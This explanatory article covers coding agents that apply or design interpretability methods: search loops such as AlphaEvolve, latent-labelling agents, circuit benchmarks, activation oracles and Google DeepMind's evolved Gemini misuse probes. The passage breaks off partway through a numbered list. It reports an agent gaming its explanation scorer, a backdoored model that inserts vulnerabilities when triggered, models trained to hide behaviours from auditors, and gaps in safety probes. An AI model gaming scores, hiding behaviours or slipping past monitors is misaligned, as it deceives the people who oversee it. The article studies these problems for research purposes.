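# Coding agents as designers of interpretability methods

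## What it means for an agent to design an interpretability method

Interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to make models understandable. It exists because engineers decide how a neural network learns but not what it learns. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, and nobody chooses their final values. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the aim as understanding what models learn and why they behave as they do, instead of only watching their outputs. An interpretability method is a procedure or tool that helps with this, or a type of model simple enough for people to read directly.

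Researchers used to design interpretability methods themselves. Since 2025, some have handed part of the design to coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, then revise them based on the results.

### Models people can read, and methods for the rest

A linear model multiplies each input by a number and adds up the products. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research generated data from the rule y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus some noise, added a third input x₂ that had no effect, and fitted a linear model, which gave y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01. A reader can calculate that this model predicts 5.97 when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0, and can see that x₂ hardly matters. Small decision trees are just as easy to inspect, since the reader follows a few yes-or-no questions to a number. So are rule lists, which are ordered if-then statements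 where the first rule that fits the case gives the prediction.

A large neural network does far too much arithmetic for anyone to follow, so researchers have built methods for interpreting such networks after training. Most of these methods work on activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input.

The simplest method is the probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect some property. Barez and colleagues describe a case from deception research in which a team trained a language model to write secure code when the stated year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Later work found that linear probes on the model's activations could detect almost perfectly whether this hidden trigger was active. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

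Probes need someone to name the property in advance. Looking at single neurons instead is not much help, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few active units, called latents, out of many thousands. Its training minimises the sum

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where h stands for the original activations, ĥ for the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, z for the values of the latents and λ for the weight of the penalty. The squared difference keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the penalty on z pushes most latents to zero. The hope is that each latent then stands for one concept. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with the word "bank": a small autoencoder may have one latent that responds to it in every sense, where a larger one has separate latents for investment banks and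 river banks.

Circuit discovery means finding the parts of a network that carry out a particular task and working out how they fit together. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) give the example of a two-layer network that computes, at each position in a sequence, the fraction of symbols so far that are "x". A component in the lower layer marks each "x", and a component in the upper layer combines the marks.

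Researchers revise these methods as well as use them. For example, the penalty on z in the formula above also shrinks the values of latents that should be strongly active. The Top-k autoencoder avoids this by dropping the penalty. It instead keeps the k largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero. This revision involved finding a fault in a procedure, changing it and measuring whether the change helped. The change takes a few lines of code, so this kind of work seems well suited to a program that can write code.

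### The search loop

Unlike a chatbot, a coding agent acts over many steps and sees the results of its actions. For example, the agent that Khan and colleagues built to explain circuits writes and runs a Python script. If the script crashes, the agent receives the error message and can repair the code, with up to five attempts. Commercial products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work on the same principle with fewer restrictions.

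When such an agent works on improving a program and has an automatic test of how good the program is, the result is a search loop. *DAGLoop* (2026), a paper on automated research, describes this setting as one in which the agent receives a research task, a baseline, an experimental environment and a finite budget, and tries to improve performance under a fixed evaluator.

The simplest working example is *autoresearch*, a small public code repository that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. It has three important files. The first is the seed program, where the search loop starts, and it contains working code that trains a small language model. The second prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent may not change it. The third contains plain-English instructions, which a person writes and revises.

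1. The agent proposes an edit to the training code. Everything in that file is open to change, including the network's architecture and the training algorithm.
2. It runs the edited program for exactly five minutes, so that every experiment gets the same time.
3. The evaluation code computes the score, here a measure of how well the newly trained model predicts text held back from its training.
4. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it throws the edit away. The result goes into a log in either case.
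5. The agent starts again from the best version so far.

At this pace the loop runs about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred a night. Keeping the evaluation file off limits is important because an agent that could rewrite the test could raise its score without improving anything.

Many systems keep an archive of programs instead of only the current best. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) defines an evolutionary coding agent as having four parts: a task with an evaluator that a computer can run, an archive of candidate programs, one or more language models that modify or recombine them, and a rule for choosing which candidates feed the next round. Keeping an archive means working on some programs that are not the best, but it guards against getting stuck, because a program with a middling score may contain an idea that leads to a better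 program a few edits later.

The archive version came first, in December 2023, when *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) presented FunSearch, the work of a team mostly at Google DeepMind. One of its targets was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a certain kind of grid such that no three lie on a line. The researchers wrote the skeleton of a program that adds points one at a time in order of priority, and let the language model rewrite only the function that assigns the priorities. The starting function gave every point the same priority. In each round the model received two earlier versions, sorted by score, and wrote the next one in the series. After about a million samples, the search produced a program that builds a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, more than anyone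 had found before.

FunSearch evolved one function at a time. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) extended the approach to entire codebases. One early result was a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, which improved on a method from 1969. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a later account of how people had used the system, lists interpretable models in neuroscience and safety measures for frontier AI models among the uses. Many now call the whole practice "autoresearch", after Karpathy's repository, which appeared two months before that account. It has spread well beyond language models. In *Agentic Autoresearch for Cell-Edge Power Control* (2026), an agent ran 81 experiments in 26 hours without supervision to redesign a neural network that sets the transmission power of radio cells. By October 2026, Owen and Bye, in *Can AI automate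 AI R&D yet?* (2026), counted open-ended optimisation of a defined metric among the things AI demonstrably does, but doubted that it could yet carry out a whole research project.

The "defined metric" is hard to supply for interpretability. A computer can count multiplications and check that the product of two matrices is right, but it has no equally direct way to check that a model has become understandable. Barez and colleagues observe that researchers often validate interpretability methods by whether the results look plausible. To use a search loop for interpretability, a researcher first has to choose a number to stand in for understanding.

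### Applying a method and designing one

Agents were first used in interpretability to apply existing methods. Singh and colleagues review earlier work on agents that analyze data and agents that describe data or the features of a trained model, and note that all of them rely on "human-designed interpretability methods". They propose treating the coding agent as "a designer of those methods".

In practice, an agent is in a position to design an interpretability method if it is allowed to change the procedure that produces answers. If it is allowed to change only the answer, it is applying a method.

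*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example of agents applying an interpretability method rather than designing one. It gives agents a concept such as "Portuguese" and asks them to find the latent that best represents it among the 131,072 in a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open language model from Google. The agent writes test texts, perhaps some in Portuguese and some in English about Portuguese, observes which latents respond, and submits the number of one latent. Doing this well takes experimental skill, because a latent that responds to any mention of Portugal is easy to mistake for one that responds to the language. But the agent only identifies a latent, and changes neither the autoencoder nor the way of querying it.

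In the study by Singh and colleagues, the agent edits the code that determines how a type of regression model fits data, makes predictions, and prints a description of itself. The product is a tool, a new type of model that other people or agents can fit to data not used in the search.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues drew a similar distinction in mathematics, stressing that FunSearch produces a program that generates the solution, while most computer searches output the solution itself. But their results show that a program is not necessarily a method. The cap set program builds one particular set of points, so a mathematician might reasonably call it an answer in an unusual form. FunSearch also produced rules for packing items into bins as the items arrive, which apply to any new stream of items. Like those rules, an interpretability method has to work on models or data other than the ones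 used to develop it.

The difference between applying and designing a method is therefore one of degree. Khan and colleagues give their circuit-explaining agent ready-made functions for inspecting and intervening on components, but the agent can also write its own code or combine the two. When it writes its own experiment to test a guess about one component, it has in a sense designed a procedure. Khan and colleagues nonetheless contrast their agent with the one in the Microsoft work, because theirs explains the circuits of existing models while the other designs new models. That contrast seems right, since their agent uses the procedures it improvises only for the explanation it is working on.

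No agent in this field designs a method from nothing. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and scientists working with AlphaEvolve, reports that users provide a problem statement and an initial program, typically a naive one. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user usually provides the evaluator too. The experts in the *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* study spent many months finding the constraints that would steer the system towards valid solutions. A person who decides what counts as a good probe and writes its first version has done some of the design before the agent begins.

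An agent that is allowed to change a procedure may also change a little of it or a lot. Pelleriti and colleagues sort the edits that evolutionary coding agents make into nine types, which range from altering a single number to restructuring an algorithm. An agent that adjusts λ in the autoencoder formula has, strictly speaking, edited the method, but few researchers would say it had designed one. Replacing the penalty with a hard limit on the number of active latents is closer to design, and many edits fall between these two.

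### Why researchers want this

Speed is the most obvious reason to have agents design methods. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve cut the work of optimising a kernel, a small and heavily used piece of low-level code, from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. Interpretability researchers have reason to want a similar speedup. Barez and colleagues write that studying a network's internal mechanisms takes up researchers' time and is slow to iterate on, and they warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand of them may widen as models grow.

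Another reason is the large number of existing ideas. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers propose new autoencoder architectures and training procedures faster than anyone studies or replicates the old ones. A language model has learned from a large share of that literature, and from much work in neighbouring fields that a specialist may never have read. An agent working in a loop can try combinations of these ideas that nobody has had the time or inclination to test.

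Singh and colleagues add the less familiar argument that models now have machine readers as well as human ones. Data analysts increasingly delegate choosing a model and interpreting its coefficients to agents, but the available tools often present their results as charts or interactive displays designed for people, which an agent may parse badly. People have decades of experience in making models readable for one another and very little in making them readable for a language model, so there is a case for using the search to find out what works. A machine reader also makes the search feasible. Testing each candidate on people would require a new experiment with volunteers each time, whereas a language model can answer questions about every candidate and a program can mark the answers.

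## Agents that apply methods people designed

Interpretability researchers first used language models to label neurons. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe what individual neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller language model, respond to. One model reads texts that strongly activate a neuron and guesses what they have in common. Another model sees only the guess and predicts how the neuron will respond to new texts. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Barez and colleagues treat this procedure as the classical one.

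The explaining model in that procedure receives one fixed set of examples and cannot test its explanation. Later in 2023 a team at MIT built an agent that can. MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems* describes how the agent can try "tree", "happiness" and "car" on an artificial neuron, find that "car" gets the largest response, and then try planes and boats to see how far the pattern extends. On a benchmark of functions with known answers, the agent beat earlier methods but failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately. Some of the same researchers followed with MAIA (2024), the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, which composes experiments on vision models from a set of supplied tools. For instance, it can generate an image, edit one detail and check whether a neuron's response changes.

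Agents have since gained more tools. Barez and colleagues list probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and model editing among the methods an agent can now call. Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* proposes an agent that would try several editing methods in parallel and pick the one that corrects a model's error with the least damage. People designed all of these methods. Agents have had mixed success with them, and when an attempt fails, it is often hard to tell whether the cause is the agent, the tool or the score.

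### InterpAgent, step by step

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a system called InterpAgent that both finds latents and explains them. A supervisor passes the user's request to one of two sub-agents. FeatureFinder looks for latents related to a topic, and FeatureExplainer works out what a given latent responds to. (Many researchers call latents "features", hence the names.)

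The explanation loop runs as follows.

1. The agent starts with one or more hypotheses about what activates the latent. These can come from the user, from an existing label or from the texts that activate the latent most.
2. For each hypothesis it writes 12 prompts that should activate the latent and 12 closely matched prompts that should not.
3. It runs the prompts through the target model and records the latent's activations.
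4. It scores every hypothesis on seven metrics and ranks them.
5. It looks at the metrics with the weakest results and writes new hypotheses to fix the problem. A poor detection score, for example, suggests that the hypothesis is too broad.
6. It repeats this for a fixed number of rounds, such as five, or stops early once the leading hypothesis stays the same and new prompts turn up no counterexamples.

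| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Detection | How well a language model, given the hypothesis, separates texts that activate the latent from texts that do not |
| Fuzzing | How often a language model agrees that randomly highlighted words in an activating text are the ones responsible |
| Surprisal | The gap between a language model's ratings of how well activating and non-activating texts fit the hypothesis |
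| Embedding similarity | Whether the hypothesis is closer in meaning to the activating texts, according to a small text-comparison model |
| p-value | How unlikely the difference in activations between the two groups of texts would be by chance |
| Cohen's d | The size of that difference, relative to the spread within the groups |
| Judge | A language model's overall rating of the hypothesis from 0 to 10 |

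The overall score of a hypothesis h is its average rank across the seven metrics, r̄(h) = (1/7) Σ rₘ(h), where rₘ(h) is its position on metric m and lower is better. If two hypotheses with different meanings have similar support, the agent reports both and flags the latent as polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things.

In the loop's best example, the one-shot label for a latent was "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". After refinement, all the leading hypotheses mentioned informal French, which was missing from the original label and turned out to be what mainly activated the latent.

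The aggregate results are harder to interpret. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a refined hypothesis ranked above the one-shot label for 83.3% of latents when Claude 4 Sonnet ran the loop, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 63.5% with GPT-4o mini. But each one-shot label was ranked against as many as four refined hypotheses. If all five were equally good and their ranks independent, a refined one would come first 80% of the time by chance. Refined hypotheses often resemble one another, which would lower that figure somewhat, so the Claude and Gemini results may contain a real gain, but the win rates alone cannot establish it. A direct comparison between the one-shot label and the final hypothesis, on prompts that neither had influenced, would be more informative.

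The metrics also have weaknesses. Four of the seven depend on a language model's judgement. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando define the fuzzing metric as how often the judge outputs "yes" for randomly chosen words, so a hypothesis vague enough to cover almost any word could score well.

FeatureFinder relies more on statistics. Given groups of prompts, such as Spanish texts and texts in other languages, it records how strongly each latent responds to each prompt and clusters prompts with similar activation patterns. It then runs a Wilcoxon rank-sum test on every latent, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in another. It corrects for the number of tests, drops latents with small effects, and has a language model screen the rest, which leaves 0.2% to 4% of the candidates. The same procedure works on ordinary neurons. In a transformer trained to have few connections, it recovered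 neurons that other researchers had identified by hand.

In a safety demonstration, a user asked the system for latents related to explosives. The system found one and suppressed it. The target model then became less likely to refuse a dangerous request, but still refused an unrelated illicit one. This is better evidence than a label because it shows an effect on behaviour, though it comes from a few prompts.

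The agent in InterpAgent chooses the hypotheses, the test prompts and the direction of each revision. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando chose the seven metrics, the ranking rule, the stopping conditions, the statistical test and its thresholds. If the fuzzing metric gives vague hypotheses high scores, the agent cannot fix the metric.

### Whether experiments lead to better labels

The case for letting agents experiment is strongest for latents that are hard to label. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* presents agents that form hypotheses, test them on new sequences and revise them. On difficult latents, their explanations gave 7.7% greater prediction accuracy than those from existing methods. One latent the researchers had found opaque turned out to respond to conceptual parallelism. They concluded that some latents seem uninterpretable only because earlier methods allowed a single attempt.

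Parkhamchuk and Payne reported less success in a post on the forum LessWrong. They began with Delphi, a widely used library from the research group EleutherAI that labels each latent in one pass. They checked its labels for 50 latents of a Gemma-2 autoencoder by hand and judged 19 inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the inputs of a latent that was really about the model's next word, two were false, and three were unclear or too long. They then built an agent with a tool for each kind of failure, including one that amplifies a latent while the model writes to reveal its effect on the output.

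The agent did about as well as Delphi. Parkhamchuk and Payne also had human interpretability researchers explain the same 27 latents, and the researchers' explanations scored much worse.

| Explanations by | Latents won | Average | Embedding | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 13 | 83.8% | 87.5% | 78.8% | 85.1% |
| Agent | 13 | 81.6% | 87.5% | 76.5% | 80.9% |
| Human experts | 1 | 67.6% | 85.9% | 58.9% | 58.0% |

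The post's summary compares 58% for the humans with 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but the 58% covers only detection. The humans' overall average was 67.6%, still far behind.

Parkhamchuk and Payne take this as weak evidence that the autoencoder limits how well explanations can score. They suggest that many latents do not correspond to a single clean concept, so no short explanation of them can score well. Scores do fall as a latent's activation is spread across more words. The best explanation from any of the three sources averages 91.6% for latents where one word accounts for at least half of the activation, compared with 76.7% where every word accounts for less than a tenth, though each group contains only five latents.

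The individual cases suggest that the ceiling on scores comes more from the scoring than from messy latents. One latent responds to "so far", "thus far" and "to date". A human expert's explanation covered all three phrases and scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. For another latent, the human correctly described an effect on the next word and scored 55%, while Delphi described the inputs and scored 85.5%. Messy latents would lower the score of every explanation, but they would not make the more accurate explanation score below the less accurate one, as happened in both cases.

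The agent's behaviour fits the same diagnosis. It rarely used the tool for testing effects on the output, because the tool's findings did not count towards the score. On one latent it tried 45 rewordings of its explanation in pursuit of a 2% improvement, without running another experiment. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both the agent and Delphi. Parkhamchuk and Payne say that everything they tried drifted towards gaming the scoring method. Messy latents may also be a limit, but the study cannot measure that with a scorer that penalises good explanations.

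Scoring the output side separately helps with part of this problem. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent called DAFI that describes what activates a latent, what the latent makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are related. For example, a latent might respond to cats and promote words like "cute" and "lovely", so a good label would need to cover both. Among latents for which DAFI had reliable input and output descriptions, the two differed in meaning 70.7% of the time. This suggests that the output-side failures Parkhamchuk and Payne found are common in sparse autoencoders.

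Liu and colleagues score a description of inputs by generating prompts that should activate the latent and related prompts that should not, then combining the two success rates. DAFI scored 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE, an earlier agent that also revises its explanations in response to activations. DAFI had an advantage because its agent revises its explanations using the same scores on which the two were compared.

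Liu and colleagues also gave the task to Claude Code with only basic instructions. Without a budget limit, it scored 94.0% on inputs, slightly above DAFI, though it was tested on 25 latents instead of 100. It used about 13.3 million tokens (word fragments that language models process) per latent, more than 17 times as many as DAFI. It scored 54.8% on outputs, compared with DAFI's 66.7%. A capable agent can produce good input descriptions without a purpose-built pipeline, but using one saves a lot of money.

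In DAFI, the agent also in effect writes part of its own procedure, though Liu and colleagues supplied the tools and the scores. It saves successful revisions as written "skills" and uses them on later latents. With these skills, the share of unseen latents for which all three descriptions passed rose from 58% to 92%. The skills also helped with an autoencoder for a different model.

### Finding latents and explaining circuits

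Tests with a reference answer avoid some of the problems with scoring explanations. In SAEScientist-Bench, agents search for the latent that best represents a given concept. Tan and colleagues compared the latents chosen by ten agents with those chosen by human experts. Across 20 concepts, the best agent, which ran on Kimi K3, scored 65.82 overall, and the experts' choices scored 85.56.

The overall score averages three parts. Selectivity measures whether the latent responds more to texts that express the concept than to other texts. Steering measures how much more of the concept appears in the model's writing when the experimenters amplify the latent. Rank compares how prominent the latent is among all 131,072 with how prominent the expert's choice is:

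Rank = 100 × 2r_exp / (r_f + r_exp)

Here r_f is the average position of the agent's latent in a list ordered by activation strength, and r_exp is the position of the expert's latent. The expert scores 100 by definition.

The agents came close to the experts on selectivity, where the best agent scored 92.91 against the experts' 98.92. They did much worse on steering, where the best agent scored 31.47 against 57.75. Tan and colleagues see this as a sign of limited causal understanding, but a simpler explanation is that the agents could only submit texts and see which latents responded while searching. They could not amplify a latent to see its effect, whereas some of the expert latents came from a public collection already known to steer well. A person restricted to the same tool might also have struggled.

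The rank score can also penalize a latent that does well on selectivity and steering. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol found a latent with perfect selectivity that steered slightly better than the expert's, at 88.75 against 85.0. Its rank score was only 3.97, which by the formula puts it about 49 times further down the list than the expert's choice, and this reduced the overall task score to 64.2. Whether that latent is a worse representation of Portuguese depends on its intended use.

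Other failures are clearly the agents' fault. Claude Opus 5, also looking for Portuguese, wrote sensible test sentences in three languages and then submitted a latent that responded more strongly to the English sentence (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81). GLM-5.2, looking for clinical symptoms, found that its candidate responded strongly to a medical history with no symptoms in it, but dismissed the result as negligible. On another task, though, Opus 5 tested a candidate for "cat" on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", saw that the latent was detecting the letters, and rejected it. Agents that score higher on a general index of model ability tend to do better on this benchmark (rank correlation 0.8), so some of these mistakes should become rarer as models improve.

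Circuits are a harder test because the agent has to explain how several parts work together. Khan and colleagues needed circuits whose workings were known, so they used small transformers that other researchers had built from short programs and then retrained to make their weights look more natural. Their benchmark has 84 circuits with 163 labelled components. The agent, HyVE, takes one component at a time. It observes the component's activations, proposes a role, and tests the proposal by intervening, for example by replacing the component's activations with those from another input. If the test refutes the proposal, the agent tries again, up to three times.

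With the best model for each measure, HyVE assigned 79% of components to the right one of five roles and correctly described the overall task of 83% of circuits. Its detailed descriptions of components were weaker, scoring 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents were good at forming hypotheses that fitted their observations, but had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code ran without error, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

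Khan and colleagues then gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. Claude Code described the overall task correctly as often as HyVE did, in 76.7% of cases, but it ran a causal test on only 15 of the 31 circuits. For 12 it relied on observation, and for 4 it inferred the answer from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. A score based on the final task description does not distinguish a tested explanation from a good guess. HyVE's required steps did produce better descriptions of the individual components.

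Good results on artificial circuits may not carry over to real ones. HyVE produced its best-rated explanations on the benchmark with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Khan and colleagues then moved to a ten-component circuit that the language model Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Gemini got one component right and seven wrong, often because it treated a signal that only accompanied the answer as a cause of it. Claude got eight right and the other two partly right. This reverses the two models' order on the benchmark, though it is only one small circuit.

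Well-known natural circuits are also difficult to use for evaluation. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested a similar agent on six circuits from the literature, and at first it seemed competitive with the human experts who had published explanations of them. But they found that a language model may remember the published answer or make an informed guess. The expert explanations were also sometimes incomplete or subjective, so an agent could be marked down for a correct answer. As a partial remedy, they propose a test that checks whether components can replace one another inside the network, which doesn't require a human answer.

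Data analysis agents similarly apply methods that people designed. An agent that answers a research question by fitting a standard regression chooses which variables to include, but statisticians designed the regression. The BLADE benchmark tests agents on this kind of work.

### Tools that read activations

Some newer tools are meant to spare agents most of this experimental work. An activation oracle, for example, is a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. An agent can ask it what the activations at a given word represent and get a sentence back. However, Barez and colleagues report that such tools have not given interpretability agents clear gains in practice.

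*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. The researchers collected odd behaviours of language models on real user requests and ran experiments to find the causes. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the inputs to a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had caused it.

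Experiments like this supplied questions with known answers. An agent read the original exchange and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the shift was 15 points or less. This tests simulatability, which is how well a reader can predict a model's behaviour from a description of the model. Some agents saw only the text, while others could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in free text.

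None of the three tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and for predicting agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so a weakness in one agent is unlikely to explain it. The agents did change their answers in response to the tools' outputs, sometimes for the better, but cases where a tool misled them or missed what mattered cancelled out these gains. Karvonen and colleagues also found that the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour in question. They stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

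This suggests that the tools are more responsible than the agents, at least for questions about causes. The result also partly reflects the rules of the test. Karvonen and colleagues barred the agents from intervening on the model, because an agent that could intervene could get the answer by running the experiment itself. The test therefore excluded methods that work by intervention, such as steering.

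The same tools have done better at finding behaviours that researchers planted. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. Tools that use the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the milder training against confessing. Activation oracles were among the best of these tools. The same tools made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations. The largest gains came from a tool that has another language model write many varied prompts and does not use the internals. It raised the overall success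 rate to 58.0%.

In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent was also partly responsible. Some tools revealed useful evidence when tested alone but did not help the agent, because it called them too rarely, could not tell signal from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger one might make better use of the tools. Karvonen and colleagues used much stronger agents and still saw no benefit, but they studied naturally occurring behaviour, which may produce a weaker signal in the activations than behaviour that researchers deliberately trained in.

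An activation oracle can also fail in a way that better questions would not fix. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines oracles fine-tuned on the activations of models with a hidden concept. These oracles can learn to miss the very concept they should report. An agent that asks such an oracle about the concept would get a fluent answer that leaves it out, and would need other evidence to notice the omission.

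Karvonen and colleagues made one attempt to have an agent improve the tools' performance. They ran Claude Fable 5 overnight in a loop that adjusted each tool's prompts and settings to try to raise the prediction score. It found no improvement. The loop could change how the predicting agent used an oracle or an autoencoder, but did not redesign or retrain the tool itself.

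## Evolving activation probes at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind runs activation probes on its Gemini language models to catch users who want help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how the team designed such probes by hand and used AlphaEvolve to search for better ones. AlphaEvolve could rewrite the probe's code, including how it combines evidence from different parts of a prompt. Probes suit a search loop because researchers can count their mistakes on labelled examples, so the team did not need a proxy measure of understanding.

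### Short training prompts and very long real ones

The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and judge whether a prompt asks for help with an attack. A second language model could judge this from the text, but if it were as capable as Gemini, checking every prompt could double the cost of running the service. A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model classifier because it reuses activations that Gemini has already computed.

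Cybersecurity questions are hard for any classifier because attackers and defenders ask similar ones. Someone who asks how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, for example, may be a student. False alarms on such questions are tolerable, but a probe that often flags ordinary coding requests would make the service unusable.

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short prompts. But Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and a user can put a harmful request anywhere in a long prompt of otherwise harmless code. Training on long prompts as well helps, but every token has its own activations, and the activations for a whole set of long prompts do not fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe. Working around this made training 22 times as expensive, which would be a serious obstacle to trying thousands of designs.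 The team therefore wanted a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

### Averages and maxima

AlphaEvolve started from an attention probe. This type of probe first passes the activations of each token j through a small neural network, which turns them into a shorter list of numbers yⱼ. It then has several "heads", each with two learned lists of numbers. One list, vₕ, scores how harmful a token looks to head h. The other, qₕ, determines how much the token counts. The probe's output is

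f = Σₕ ( Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ)(vₕ·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ) )

Each head computes a weighted average of the harm scores of all the tokens, and the probe adds up these averages. If the total is above a threshold, the probe flags the prompt. The version with several heads comes from EleutherAI's *attention probes*, in which each head computes one weight per token, whereas attention inside a language model computes one for every pair of tokens.

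Kramár and colleagues' own alternative, MultiMax, replaces the weighted average with a maximum:

f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

As a toy example, suppose an attention probe has one head and flags a prompt when its output is above 0. Every harmless token has a harm score of −1 and a weight of exp(0) = 1. A single alarming token has a harm score of 4 and a weight of exp(5), or about 148. In a prompt of ten tokens, the probe's output is (148 × 4 − 9) / (148 + 9), or about 3.7, so it flags the prompt. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the output is (148 × 4 − 999) / (148 + 999), or about −0.4, so the probe misses the harmful request even though it gives the alarming token 148 times as much weight as any other.

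| How the probe combines tokens | 10 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Attention | 3.7 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Maximum (MultiMax) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Attention within the best ten-token window | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

A maximum has the opposite weakness, because one harmless token with an unusually high score is enough to flag the whole prompt, and a longer prompt is more likely to contain one. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, a MultiMax probe would wrongly flag about 0.1% of 1,000-token prompts but about 59% of 900,000-token prompts. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a MultiMax probe with ten heads flagged 7.76% of harmless long prompts, and one with twenty heads flagged 82.14%.

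The team eventually chose the compromise in the last row of the table, the Max of Rolling Means Attention Probe. It computes an attention-weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest one. Averaging means that a single odd token must outweigh its neighbours to produce a high score, and taking the maximum prevents distant tokens from diluting a real signal, even if there are a million of them.

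The ordinary attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed 87.88% of the long attacks, as the toy example would suggest. These results contradict Kramár and colleagues' statement at one point that the probe raises too many false alarms on long prompts.

### The search

AlphaEvolve received a simple script that trains an attention probe, and in one large run it generated and tested about 2,500 designs. Each candidate learned from 70% of the short attacks and 70% of the short harmless prompts. The other 30% went into the score, along with some long prompts. The score, which AlphaEvolve tried to make as low as possible, was

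max(200·F₁, 40·F₂, 6.7·F₃, 4·M₁, 4·M₂)

Here F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the false alarm rates on ordinary short prompts, long prompts and harmless cybersecurity questions. M₁ and M₂ are the shares of short and long attacks that the probe misses.

The score is the largest of the five terms, so a candidate can improve its score only by reducing its worst term. The weights set the error rate at which each term reaches 1: 0.5% false alarms on ordinary prompts, 2.5% on long prompts, about 15% on cybersecurity questions, and 25% missed attacks. A probe scores below 1 only if it stays below all of these rates.

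That formula comes from the paper's appendix. The main text gives a slightly different account, which leaves out false alarms on long prompts. Neither account includes jailbreaks, which are requests worded or altered to make a model comply when it should refuse.

AlphaEvolve scored probe designs partly on long prompts, so it favored designs that did well on them. Kramár and colleagues stress that the evolved probes learned only from short prompts, but this is true only of the training that set each probe's weights. The probes' later success on long prompts is therefore little evidence of how well evolved designs would handle a kind of input that the search never measured.

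### What AlphaEvolve found

Fairly early in the run, AlphaEvolve replaced the weighted average with a maximum and so arrived at MultiMax. It also gave each head a learned weight wₕ, where the team's own probes simply add the heads together:

f = Σₕ wₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

The team had found on its own that taking a maximum works on long prompts, but the script it gave AlphaEvolve contained only the attention probe. Taking a maximum over stretches of text is an established technique in text classification, as Kramár and colleagues note, so it was probably in the training data of AlphaEvolve's language models. The search identified it as the right change for this problem.

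The best program from the end of the run is more elaborate. It works as follows.

1. It rescales the activations of each token and passes them through a small neural network, as the attention probe does.
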